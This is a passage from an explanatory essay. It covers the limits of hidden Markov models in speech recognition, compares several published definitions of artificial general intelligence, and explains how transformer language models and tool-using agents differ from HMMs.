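I is the information the past gives about the future, and H is the uncertainty about the present state. H is greatest when all N states are equally likely. The two-state voice detector can therefore carry at most one bit of information from past to future, and a 12-state model of English letters can carry at most about 3.6 bits.

This limit also applies to the forward algorithm. The algorithm stores a separate probability for every state, but those probabilities are only a guess about which of the N states the process is in. Knowing the past can therefore improve the model's predictions of the entire future by at most log₂ N bits on average.

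Ghahramani and Jordan point out that the number of states an HMM needs grows quickly with the amount of information it carries about the past. To carry 30 bits, it needs 2³⁰ states, or about 1.07 billion. Thirty bits is roughly the information in a nine-digit number. If somebody reads out such a number, talks briefly about something else and then repeats it, an HMM would need about a billion states to predict the repetition, and its transition table would have more than 10¹⁸ entries.

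The same arithmetic explains why N stays small in the language models of speech recognizers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 2.5 billion possible pairs of previous words, so remembering just two words takes about 31 bits. A program need not store most of those pairs, because they never occur, but Gales and Young still list N-gram models among the things that greatly expand the search.

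Ghahramani and Jordan proposed splitting the state into separate variables, like the on/off switches in the previous section. Thirty of these variables can carry the same 30 bits with only 30 small transition tables. But each signal depends on all the variables at once, so evidence about one changes the probabilities of the others, and an exact calculation has to consider every combination. By their formula, that takes on the order of 64 billion operations per step, compared with about 10¹⁸ for an ordinary HMM of the same size. This is still impractical for most purposes, so they developed approximations. On a set of melodies from Bach's chorales, the split model captured statistical structure that an ordinary HMM could not.

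### How speech recognition moved on

Research groups at Carnegie Mellon University and IBM laid the foundations of HMM speech recognition in the 1970s. In his 1989 tutorial, Rabiner credits Baker at Carnegie Mellon and Jelinek and his colleagues at IBM. Computers were slow, so systems of the 1980s usually handled either a large vocabulary from one speaker, who had to pause between words, or a small vocabulary from any speaker. In the early 1990s researchers turned to continuous speech from any speaker, starting with an artificial task that had a 1,000-word vocabulary. By the mid-1990s, dictation with no vocabulary restrictions worked reasonably well. Gales and Young wrote in 2008 that almost all large-vocabulary systems used HMMs.

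The first big change replaced only part of the HMM. Hinton and colleagues at the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM replaced the bell curves with a neural network with several layers. The network took in a window of neighboring slices, 11 in some systems, and estimated the probability of each HMM state. The HMM still handled the order and timing of the sounds, and an older HMM system first had to label the training data.

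They reported these word error rates, which count the words that a system gets wrong, leaves out or wrongly inserts, as a percentage of the words actually spoken:

| Task | Hours of training speech | HMM with bell curves | HMM with neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard (telephone conversations) | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% |
| English broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% |
| Bing voice search (whole sentences wrong) | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% |
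| YouTube | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% |
| Google Voice Input | 5,870 | 16.0% (with far more training data) | 12.3% |

The gain on Switchboard is the most striking, and the gain on broadcast news is modest by comparison. An HMM with bell curves needed 2,000 hours of speech, adjustment to each speaker, and several passes over the recording to reach 18.6% on Switchboard.

Hinton and colleagues concluded that most of the improvement came from using the information in neighboring slices and from predicting the detailed states that depend on a phone's neighbors. The first finding is consistent with other evidence about where HMMs go wrong. Wegmann and colleagues compared real speech data with artificial data that obeyed the HMM's independence assumptions. Recognition errors almost disappeared on the artificial data, so the dependence between slices that the model ignores caused a significant share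 of its mistakes.

In their 2013 conference talk *Ouch*, Cohen and Wegmann said that nearly all commercial and research recognizers still used the HMM, although they found such systems "maddeningly brittle".

Today's leading speech recognition systems don't use HMMs, as far as anyone outside the companies can tell. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public ranking that covered 86 systems by March 2026. It sorts the open models by the part that produces the text, and none of its categories is an HMM. The leader on short English recordings, Cohere Labs Transcribe, had an average word error rate of 5.42%, which can't be compared directly with the 2012 figures because the test recordings are different. Six of the top ten systems produced their text with a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. Two others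 were commercial systems whose makers don't disclose the design, so they could contain an HMM, though this is unlikely.

*Design of the IBM Granite 5.0 TurboCTC ASR Model* (Kingsbury, Saon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the most accurate system on the ranking was a speech language model, which connects a speech network to an LLM. The IBM model it describes was the fastest, and a companion model trained on more data came within 0.7% of the leader's accuracy. Neither uses an LLM to transcribe. Instead, a single neural network with 470 million parameters turns sound directly into pieces of words. It needs no phones or pronunciation dictionary because its 16,384 word pieces come from the training transcripts.

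It keeps some of the older design. The input is still the energy in each frequency band, now with 80 bands, and how fast each energy is changing. The training method adds up the probabilities of all the ways to line up the text with the sound, much as the forward algorithm adds up paths. It also assumes that the outputs at different moments are independent given the sound. To soften this assumption, the IBM researchers feed the network's provisional guesses from its middle layer into the layers above. Without that step, the average error rate rose from 5.83% to 6.00%.

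Removing the HMM did not make this system general. It transcribes English speech, as its predecessors did, and does it far better.

### Which limits are built in

Error rates in HMM speech recognition fell for decades, even as critics called the model inadequate for speech. Bilmes (2004) argued in *What HMMs Can't Do* that HMMs can, in theory, represent any probability distribution. For sequences of limited length, an HMM could do this by having a separate state for every possible history, so that each signal can depend on everything before it. With enough states, the memory limit and the independence assumptions no longer restrict the model.

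The number of states limits a hidden Markov model's memory. Storing the last ten characters of a text exactly, with an alphabet of 27 symbols, takes about 200 trillion states. More training data doesn't raise this limit, so a two-state model trained on every book ever written would still store only one bit. Extra states also require more data, because otherwise most of them would never come up in training.

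Neural networks seem to have the advantage here because they share what they learn. Hinton and colleagues explain that a model made of many separate bell curves uses its parameters inefficiently, since each parameter applies to only a small fraction of the data. Ghahramani and Jordan describe the HMM as essentially this kind of model, in which the state determines which component applies. An ordinary HMM therefore has to learn the same thing separately in each state, unless engineers have pooled the states by hand.

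Other limits do not depend on the model's size. Some Bayesian versions of the HMM can infer the number of states from the data, but a person still has to decide what counts as a signal and what the model is for. Adding states also does not give an HMM actions to take or goals to pursue, which have to come from another program or a different kind of model.

An HMM is narrow because broad ability would take too many states, not because it only predicts sequences. If Bilmes is right, some HMM could represent the probabilities of all texts up to a given length, including texts in which people answer questions and plan experiments, so its output would cover an enormous range of subjects. But carrying even 100 bits from one paragraph to the next would take about 10³⁰ states, no matter how its designers merged the histories. Nobody could store the tables of probabilities for that many states or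 find enough text to estimate them.

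## What definitions of general intelligence require

A speech recognizer built on an HMM fails every serious definition of general intelligence, but for different reasons. Some definitions exclude it because it can't learn a new task, and others because transcription is only one of thousands of kinds of paid work. A machine could overcome one of these limits but not the other, so two people using different definitions can watch the same machine and disagree about whether it is strong AI.

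### Five ingredients

Most definitions combine some of these five ingredients:

- range: how many kinds of task the system must handle;
- performance: how well it must do them;
- learning: whether it must pick up tasks that nobody prepared it for;
- autonomy: how far it must work without a person directing it;
- comparison group: which humans it has to match.

Small changes of wording can greatly change what a definition requires. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, compare three company definitions. Microsoft describes AGI as the point at which an AI can match human performance at all tasks. Google's definition requires matching humans at most cognitive tasks, and OpenAI's requires outperforming them at most economically valuable work. A machine that matched people at every desk job but couldn't unblock a drain might meet Google's definition. It would fail Microsoft's, which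 covers all tasks, and OpenAI's, which requires the machine to do better than people.

None of the three companies specifies which humans it means. Fletcher and Khan point out that the comparison could be with the best human at each task, a randomly chosen one, or an average. An average adult can't read a chest X-ray or design a bridge, so a machine at that level in everything couldn't do most skilled jobs. A machine at the level of a working expert in each field could do them. A machine that had to match the best person in every field would need a combination of abilities that no human has ever had.

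Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child adapts quickly to new situations but lacks the knowledge and experience to do many things that an adult finds easy. The answer depends on whether intelligence is defined as what a system can do now, which favors the adult, or as the ability to learn, which may favor the child.

Autonomy depends on how much people supervise a system as well as on what the system can do. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) adapt a six-level scale from self-driving cars, ranging from a system that acts only as its user dictates to one that performs all tasks without oversight. A speech recognizer would be at the second level because it automates a single task. At the fourth level, the system does most of the work but still needs a person's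 input for critical decisions. They don't consider the top level a desirable goal unless the system is contained, has limited capabilities and is robustly aligned with human aims. Developers might therefore sensibly choose not to build AGI if its definition includes full autonomy.

### Legg and Hutter: success in every possible environment

Shane Legg, who suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", later worked with Marcus Hutter on a mathematical definition of intelligence that does not refer to humans. They started from the informal definition that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

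An agent here is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. The environment sends back new observations and a reward, which is a number measuring how well the agent is doing. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If each coin instead lands heads 90% of the time, two heads come up in 81% of rounds and one head in only 18%, so an agent that can learn from its results will switch to guessing two.

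The full definition adds up the agent's success over all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ

The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent, described as a rule that turns everything it has seen and done so far into its next action.
- μ is an environment, described as a rule that turns the same history into the next observation and reward. It may involve chance, but a computer must be able to calculate the probabilities.
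- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes the environment.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight the environment gets. An environment with a 10-bit description gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description gets about one millionth.
- Υ(π), the total, is the agent's universal intelligence.

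Legg and Hutter had to define the expected reward V carefully, because an agent can do well early or late. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round, while another spends 80 rounds exploring at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds the first leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 the second leads by 936 to 900. One solution is to make later rewards count for less, but someone would then have to decide how much less. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so the way each environment gives out its rewards determines how much early success matters.

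Nobody can compute the total, mainly because of K. To show that the shortest description of an environment is 1,000 bits long, we would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those programs run for so long that we can't tell whether they will ever produce the right output, and Turing proved that no general procedure can determine which programs will eventually stop. The infinite number of environments is less of a problem, since the weights shrink fast enough to keep the sum finite. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the measure as "only asymptotically computable". This means a computer can produce estimates that approach the true value, but we can't tell how close the latest one is. Legg and Veness concede that this makes it hard to build a practical test.

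An HMM is not an agent in this sense, because it takes no actions. We could treat the words in its transcript as actions, but it would produce them in the same way whatever reward it received, so it would do well only in environments that happened to reward accurate transcription. Any program describing such an environment would have to produce realistic speech, so it would be very long. If the program were a million bits long, perfect transcription would add at most 2^(−1,000,000) to the HMM's score.

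The definition captures the difference between narrow and general intelligence well. Legg and Hutter observe that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

The weights are harder to defend. Legg and Hutter justify them with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts their idea of judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects this justification. Even if simple hypotheses are more likely to be true, it doesn't follow that success in simple environments should count for more. The weights also depend on the programming language. Changing the language can shorten one environment's description by 20 bits and so multiply its weight by about a million.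 The sum needs weights to stay finite, but these make a surgeon's skill count for almost nothing compared with success in a few tiny games. No score corresponds to human ability either, so the formula can rank machines in principle but can't be used to identify which are strong AI.

### Chollet: how efficiently a system gains skill

François Chollet, an AI researcher, put learning at the center. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks. The measure takes account of three things:

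- priors, meaning the knowledge that the system started with;
- experience, meaning the data or practice it has had;
- generalization difficulty, meaning how far the new situations differ from what it has already met.

Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and reach 90% accuracy on a new puzzle, one after 10 examples and the other after 10,000. They are equally skilled, but the first is more intelligent by Chollet's definition. He measures efficiency because engineers can produce almost any level of skill by supplying enough built-in knowledge or enough practice, so skill alone is weak evidence of how a system will cope with something new.

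Chollet would rate an HMM differently depending on which part we assess. A trained speech recognizer acquires no new skills, so its efficiency at acquiring them is zero. The Baum–Welch algorithm, which trains HMMs, does acquire skill. In Stamp's experiment, it separated vowels from consonants after starting with very little knowledge of English. Speech recognition is a less impressive case, because engineers supplied most of the recognizer's structure and training it still took hundreds or thousands of hours of recordings, both of which Chollet would count against it.

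Chollet also thinks that intelligence is always relative to a range of tasks, so he would compare a general AI with humans and give it starting knowledge similar to theirs. His ARC puzzles, the predecessors of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, take this approach. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a rule that changes one colored grid into another, and the solver has to work out the rule.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that our broad everyday idea of intelligence reduces to it. This doubt applies even more to strong AI, which means matching human abilities. A system could learn faster than any person and still know nothing about medicine or law. It would score highly on Chollet's measure, but a hospital could not use it until someone had taught it medicine.

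The definition is also difficult to apply, because an examiner has to know what prior knowledge the system had and how much practice it has had. This is fairly easy to establish for an HMM, because engineers wrote down its structure and counted the hours of speech used to train it. It is much harder for a model trained on a large part of the internet, because nobody can be sure which puzzles appeared in its training data in some other form. The formal version of the definition uses the same mathematics of shortest programs as Legg and Hutter's, so in practice researchers have to settle for tests that approximate it.

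### Morris and colleagues: separate grades for depth and breadth

Legg was also one of the Google DeepMind researchers, led by Meredith Ringel Morris, who proposed the "Levels of AGI" in 2023, which grade performance and generality separately. As quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), performance is the "depth" of a system's capabilities, or how it compares with humans on a given task. Generality is the "breadth" of those capabilities, or the range of tasks on which the system reaches a target level of performance.

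The scale for performance has five levels above no AI at all:

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| Expert | At least as good as the top 10% of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | At least as good as the top 1% of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than all humans |

Each level can apply to a narrow system or a general one. An HMM speech recognizer is narrow, and its level depends on how it compares with skilled human transcribers on the same recordings. It could rise from emerging to superhuman without becoming more general. Separating performance from generality prevents the common mistake of treating an outstanding result on one task as progress toward AGI.

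Morris and colleagues also treated autonomy as separate from capability, since a system can be highly capable even if people choose to supervise it closely. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses rival definitions of AGI, credits them with making this distinction clear. But it finds that they didn't fully explain how to turn human percentiles into levels, and that nobody has fixed a procedure for choosing the benchmarks or revising the scale. Those decisions remain linked to Google DeepMind, a company with an interest in the result. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the levels, likewise says that existing efforts cover only part of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with human performance. It proposes a list of the cognitive abilities an AGI should match.

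One could also object that generality comes in degrees, while the levels apply to only two kinds of system, narrow and general. One program might transcribe English, another might transcribe and translate fifty languages, and a third might also summarize the recordings and answer questions about them. With only two categories, we must either call the second program as narrow as the first or say that one more feature has made it general.

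This objection seems right, and it also applies to the terms "narrow AI" and "strong AI". A system that does "a small family of tasks" is already broader than one that does a single task. But measuring degrees of generality requires a way to count tasks. Transcribing English could count as one task, or transcribing telephone calls, lectures and speech in noisy restaurants could count as three. Until people agree on how to count, a finer scale will rank the obvious cases correctly, but people will still disagree about the rest. Even so, a finer scale is better than having to call every system either narrow or strong.

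### Hendrycks and colleagues: the abilities of a well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes its list of the abilities to count from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities. Psychologists derived the classification by giving people many different tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people tended to do well.

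The scoring works as follows:

1. Divide general intelligence into ten broad abilities, each worth 10%.
2. Divide each ability into narrower ones and share out the 10% among them.
3. Give each narrow ability a set of example tasks, with a pass mark in some cases.
4. Award points for the abilities in which the system is proficient, and add them up. A total of 100% means AGI.

They published these scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

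| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories. In one of the tests, the examiner shows the system a phone number and asks for it after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. Both also lost points for making things up. A system passes that part only if it gives false answers to fewer than 5% of a set of factual questions, without using a search engine.

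This method gives a more definite answer for an HMM than any of the other methods does. Speech recognition is worth 4% of the total score. A system earns the first 2% if it gets fewer than 5.83% of words wrong, the human error rate, on a set of clear recordings. It earns the other 2% if it gets fewer than 12.69% wrong on a harder set. Even a perfect speech recognizer would therefore score only 4%. GPT-5 scored 4% for speech recognition and 53% for everything else.

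Hendrycks and colleagues admit that the total can mislead. A system that scored 90% overall but 0% for long-term memory would have what they call a form of "amnesia", so they recommend reporting all ten scores. The total weights the ten abilities equally, but other weights would be reasonable. If long-term memory storage counted for half the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-4 would score 15% and GPT-5 about 32%. GPT-5 would still be ahead, but its score would no longer suggest that it was more than halfway to AGI.

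A deeper problem is that the list describes how abilities divide up in people. A person who can repeat a long string of digits will usually be good at other kinds of short-term memory too, so a psychologist can learn a lot from a brief test. We can't assume that a machine's abilities go together as a person's do. It may pass the sample of tasks and fail at things that any person who passed them could do. Hendrycks and colleagues partly guard against this by defining the tasks broadly and treating success on any particular set of questions as necessary but not sufficient. But examiners then have to use their judgment, and two of them may award different scores.

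People also disagree about whether a machine needs human abilities if it can do the same work another way. A model with no long-term memory can reread its notes, and one with unreliable recall can search the web. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they hide weaknesses. Rereading everything takes a lot of computation, and they think it fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. If they're right, the weakness should show up on a job that lasts several weeks. If the system did that job as well as a person, it would be hard to explain why the way it remembers should disqualify it as strong AI.

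Under this definition, a score of 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered all the tested areas, not just anyone with a college degree. Many well-educated adults would presumably fall short of it. But the definition leaves out physical skills and specialized professional knowledge, so a system could score 100% and still be unable to do many people's jobs.

### OpenAI: most economically valuable work

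OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." This definition is useful because it measures work, which matters to almost everyone. It also sets a high threshold, since a system has to do better than people, not just match them, and do so without close supervision.

Transcription is economically valuable, and a cheap speech recognizer may well do it better than a hurried typist. But transcription is a tiny share of all paid work, so an HMM falls far short of the threshold. Thousands of narrow systems, each excellent at one job, could in theory cover most of the economy. Because the charter refers to "systems" in the plural, a literal reader might count such a collection as AGI, even though no single system in it is general.

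"Most" is the vaguest word in the definition, because it could refer to occupations, hours worked or wages earned. Fletcher and Khan describe a more precise version from Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. He proposes an "Economic Turing Test", which an AI passes if an employer hires it for a job without knowing it is an AI. He prefers the term "transformative AI" to AGI, and would say it had arrived once AI could pass this test for half of all jobs, weighted by money.

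Economic value is a poor guide to intelligence, however. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone earns billions of dollars without being generally intelligent. They had in mind reports that OpenAI and Microsoft once tied AGI to $100 billion in profits, a figure a sufficiently popular narrow product could reach. The charter avoids this mistake by defining AGI in terms of performance at work rather than profit, but its definition has a related weakness. When machines make a kind of work very cheap, people stop paying much for it, and the work that remains valuable is by definition the work machines can't yet do. Anyone applying the test should therefore fix the list of jobs in advance, or the threshold could keep rising as AI improves.

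A fixed list would also give companies less room than a vague definition to argue for whichever date of AGI's arrival suits them. Fletcher and Khan note that declaring AGI has had consequences under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, so both companies had financial reasons to care when it happened.

### Is generality the wrong target?

All these definitions assume that generality is a sensible aim. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, reject that assumption in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that humans aren't general, since evolution fitted us to a narrow range of tasks that mattered for survival, and that we seem general to ourselves only because we don't notice what we can't do.

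Their example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the greatest chess player of all time. Ordinary computers beat him easily, so they conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no learning method is best for every problem. They argue that a system with limited resources will therefore do better if it concentrates on some tasks, so protein folding and laundry folding should be left to different AIs.

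In place of AGI, they propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and to perform useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns. A finished HMM recognizer would fail this test as completely as it fails Chollet's, because it is specialized but can't adapt.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected that an earlier version of this argument confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He considers the human brain general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have too little of all three to handle more than a tiny fraction of possible problems.

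Strong AI doesn't require the ability to solve every possible problem. People can probably solve only a tiny fraction of them, and a machine that could learn any job a person can do would be general enough to qualify, even if it failed at most of the problems a mathematician could invent. The no free lunch theorem is consistent with this, because it averages over all possible problems, including vast numbers with no pattern to learn. The tasks people care about share a great deal of structure, so a learning method can fit that structure and lose nothing important by failing elsewhere.

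Their own target is also very general. A system that could exceed humans at *any* human task after some practice would have to cover the whole human range and more, which would be a stricter test than most definitions of AGI. They limit the tasks beyond that range to those with "utility", but don't define the word. That leaves them with advice about how to build such a system, perhaps by combining specialized parts, and a good reason to measure learning speed.

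Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, accepts generality as a goal but argues that it makes no sense to call a system general without naming a distribution of tasks. A distribution is a list of possible tasks together with how often each one comes up. One of his conditions for AGI is breadth:

P(score on a random task ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here θ is the pass mark and δ is the share of tasks the system may fail. If δ is 0.05, it must pass at least 95% of them. Majumdar adds conditions for other abilities, such as learning within a task, using tools and judging its own chances of success. All of these conditions depend on the distribution.

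He then proves that the same system can count as AGI under one distribution of tasks and fail under another. In the proof, each distribution contains only one task, which the system does well in the first and badly in the second. Similarly, an HMM recognizer would meet the condition for breadth if transcription were the only task, though most people would say that such a distribution doesn't test breadth at all. The natural response is to require a wide distribution, such as one drawn from the jobs people do or from the abilities on Hendrycks and colleagues' list.

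Majumdar's proof covers only changes in the distribution larger than δ, so it doesn't support his further claim that "arbitrarily small" changes can destroy AGI. The proof works by making the system more likely to face a task it fails. If the system fails a share f of tasks, and we move a share η of the distribution onto tasks it fails, its new failure rate is f + η(1 − f). With f at 2% and δ at 5%, η has to exceed about 3.1% before the system loses its AGI status. A system that had only just passed would lose it after a much smaller change, but this is true of any test with a pass mark.

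The best reply to Majumdar is therefore to accept his main point and name the tasks. A claim can be relative and still be definite, just as a car's speed is relative to the road. Without named tasks, others can't check a claim that a machine is "generally intelligent", but they can check a claim that it matches a median professional on 95% of the tasks in a published list of office jobs.

### The definitions side by side

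| Definition | Threshold | Test | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter: success at goals in all computable environments | None, since every agent gets a score | Nobody can run it exactly | Any link to human tasks or human ability |
| Chollet: efficiency in gaining skill | None fixed, but humans are the standard | Unfamiliar puzzles with few examples | How much the system can already do |
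| Morris and colleagues: separate grades for performance and generality | Five levels based on human percentiles | Benchmarks that somebody still has to choose | Degrees of generality |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: the mental abilities of a well-educated adult | 100% across ten abilities | Tasks adapted from human psychological tests | Physical skills and professional know-how |
| OpenAI: most economically valuable work | Outperforming humans | None specified | Unpaid tasks, and which humans to compare with |
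| Goldfeder and colleagues: adapting to exceed humans | Superhuman at any human task after learning it | Speed of learning new tasks | What makes a task useful |
| Majumdar: competence relative to a distribution of tasks | A pass mark and an allowed failure rate | Random tasks from the stated distribution | Which distribution to choose |

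## How large language models differ from hidden Markov models

GPT-5 scored far higher on Hendrycks and colleagues' list of abilities than any speech recognizer could. Yet it is built on an LLM, which does the same basic job as a hidden Markov model. Both learn from data how to assign probabilities to sequences.

An LLM treats text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these predictions:

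P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The two-state voice detector can do this too. It assigns a probability of 0.55 to a quiet first signal, 0.304 to a loud signal after that, and 0.508 to a second loud signal after those two. The product is about 0.085, the same total the forward algorithm gave.

Training is also similar. Baum–Welch changes an HMM's tables to make the recordings more probable. Pretraining, the first stage of an LLM's training, changes its parameters to make a vast collection of text more probable.

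### Every language model is a Markov chain

*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) proves that any model that predicts the next token from a limited context is a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present one. The state is the whole context, meaning all the text the model can currently take into account, up to a maximum length called the context window.

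If the vocabulary is 0 and 1 and the window is three tokens long, there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible contexts. Adding a 1 to the context 01 moves the chain to 011. The window is now full, so adding a 0 pushes out the oldest digit and moves the chain to 110. Zekri and colleagues trained a tiny language model on 40 such digits, then gave it every possible context and wrote out its 14-by-14 transition table.

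Every state in this chain is observable, so an LLM is formally closer to Markov's 1913 model of the letters in *Eugene Onegin* than to an HMM.

The result says little about what an LLM can do, however. The proof relies only on the limited window and the next-token probabilities, so it applies equally well to a model that guesses at random. The number of states is also far too large for anyone to write down the table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 1,000, the number of full contexts is:

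50,000^1,000 ≈ 10^4,699

Zekri and colleagues put the number of possible transitions for GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, at about 10^9,632. GPT-3's training text had about 5 × 10^11 tokens, so it could include only a tiny fraction of them. An N-gram model, which counts what followed each context in its training text, would have no counts for the rest. GPT-3 could still continue texts that nobody had written before, and calling it a Markov chain doesn't explain how.

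One experiment compared the predictions of Gemma 2B, a small Google model, with those of a counting method on sequences from various Markov chains. The two did about equally well on a chain with three states, but the LLM did better on a chain with 700. Those 700 states were positions along a line, and the process wandered randomly among them. Counting treats positions 350 and 351 as unrelated, while the LLM may have learned from ordinary text that they are neighbors.

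### How a transformer predicts the next token

Nearly all LLMs are transformers, a type of neural network that works as follows:

1. Look up a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each token in the context, and add information about the token's position.
2. Update each token's vector with information from earlier tokens. This step is attention.
3. Pass each vector separately through a small neural network that changes it further.
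4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 in the next layer, which has its own parameters.
5. Convert the last token's final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and turn the scores into probabilities.

To write text, a program picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats the process. Qwen3.5-9B, one of the models that Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, has 32 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and a context window of 262,144 tokens.

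Training sets the numbers in the vectors along with all the other parameters. Words that appear in similar contexts tend to get similar vectors, as "cup" and "mug" probably do. In an N-gram model, counting "cup of tea" 300 times provides no information about "mug of tea". A transformer treats similar vectors similarly, so most of what it learns about one phrase carries over to the other. This partly explains how it handles contexts that were not in its training data.

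Attention lets a token's vector take in information from any earlier token in the window. From each token's vector, the model calculates three more vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the present token's query, q, with the key kᵢ of each token i up to and including the present one, and turns the results into weights:

sᵢ = (q · kᵢ) / √d

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products, and d is the number of entries in each vector. The model then multiplies each value by its weight aᵢ, adds up the results, and uses the total to update the current token's vector.

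In the text "Ana put the milk in the fridge and the bread on the shelf. The milk is in the", the scores at the last word might be 4 for "fridge", 1 for "shelf" and 0 for "bread". If we ignore the other words, the weights are 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, so nearly all the information comes from "fridge", and the model can give that word a high probability. A real transformer does this many times in each layer, with separate queries, keys and values each time.

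A hidden Markov model would need about a billion states to store a nine-digit number. A transformer keeps a vector for every token in its context window, so the digits remain available. This requires extra computation, since each round of attention over 1,000 tokens compares about 500,000 pairs. Text that has dropped out of the window is no longer available to the model.

An LLM's designers choose its vocabulary, number of layers and training objective, but they don't have to choose its tasks. The training text includes translations, recipes, proofs and computer programs, and the model uses a single set of parameters to predict them all. Engineers have to rebuild an HMM for each new task, but a user can switch an LLM from translation to arithmetic by changing the prompt, the text the model receives as input.

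A large language model can also pick up a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. This is called in-context learning. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) describes giving GPT-3 a line stating that Albert Einstein was German, another stating that Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and then the words "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gave the highest probability to "Polish", although "a physicist" would also have been a sensible continuation.

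### From predictor to agent

After pretraining alone, a model continues text whether or not the continuation is useful. Given a customer's complaint, it may add a second complaint. Developers therefore train it further, usually first on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the training algorithm changes the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more probable. For a programming task, the score might depend on whether the code passes a set of tests. Because this training rewards high scores rather than a close match to what people wrote, the model can in principle learn methods that appear nowhere in its training text.

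Tools let the model affect things outside the conversation. The model writes a command in an agreed format, such as a web search or a piece of code. The software around the model, called the harness, runs the command and adds the result to the context. The harness can also save notes to a file and put them back into the context later, so information remains available after it leaves the context window. The system's state then includes these files as well as the context, and Zekri and colleagues' chain describes only the model.

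A speech recognizer outputs words, and a separate program determines how to act on them. An LLM in a harness produces the next action itself and can produce a different one after receiving the result, which makes the combined system an agent in Legg and Hutter's sense. The LLM's actions are text, so they can include any command the harness will accept, and nobody has to list them in advance. People still set the tasks and the scoring used in training.

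### In-context learning from a mixture of HMMs

Nobody had trained GPT-3 specifically to learn from examples in a prompt, so researchers wanted to know where the ability came from. Xie and colleagues suggested that it came from the way ordinary documents stick to a theme. To predict the later sentences of a short biography, it helps to have worked out from the earlier ones that the document is a biography. They called such a theme a concept, and argued that a prompt full of examples works in the same way:

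P(output | prompt) = Σ P(output | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt), summed over all concepts

Suppose two concepts, "name, then nationality" and "name, then occupation", are initially equally likely, and each example in the prompt is four times as probable under the first. After one example, the odds favor nationality 4 to 1. After five, they are 1,024 to 1 (4⁵ to 1), so the prediction depends almost entirely on the right concept.

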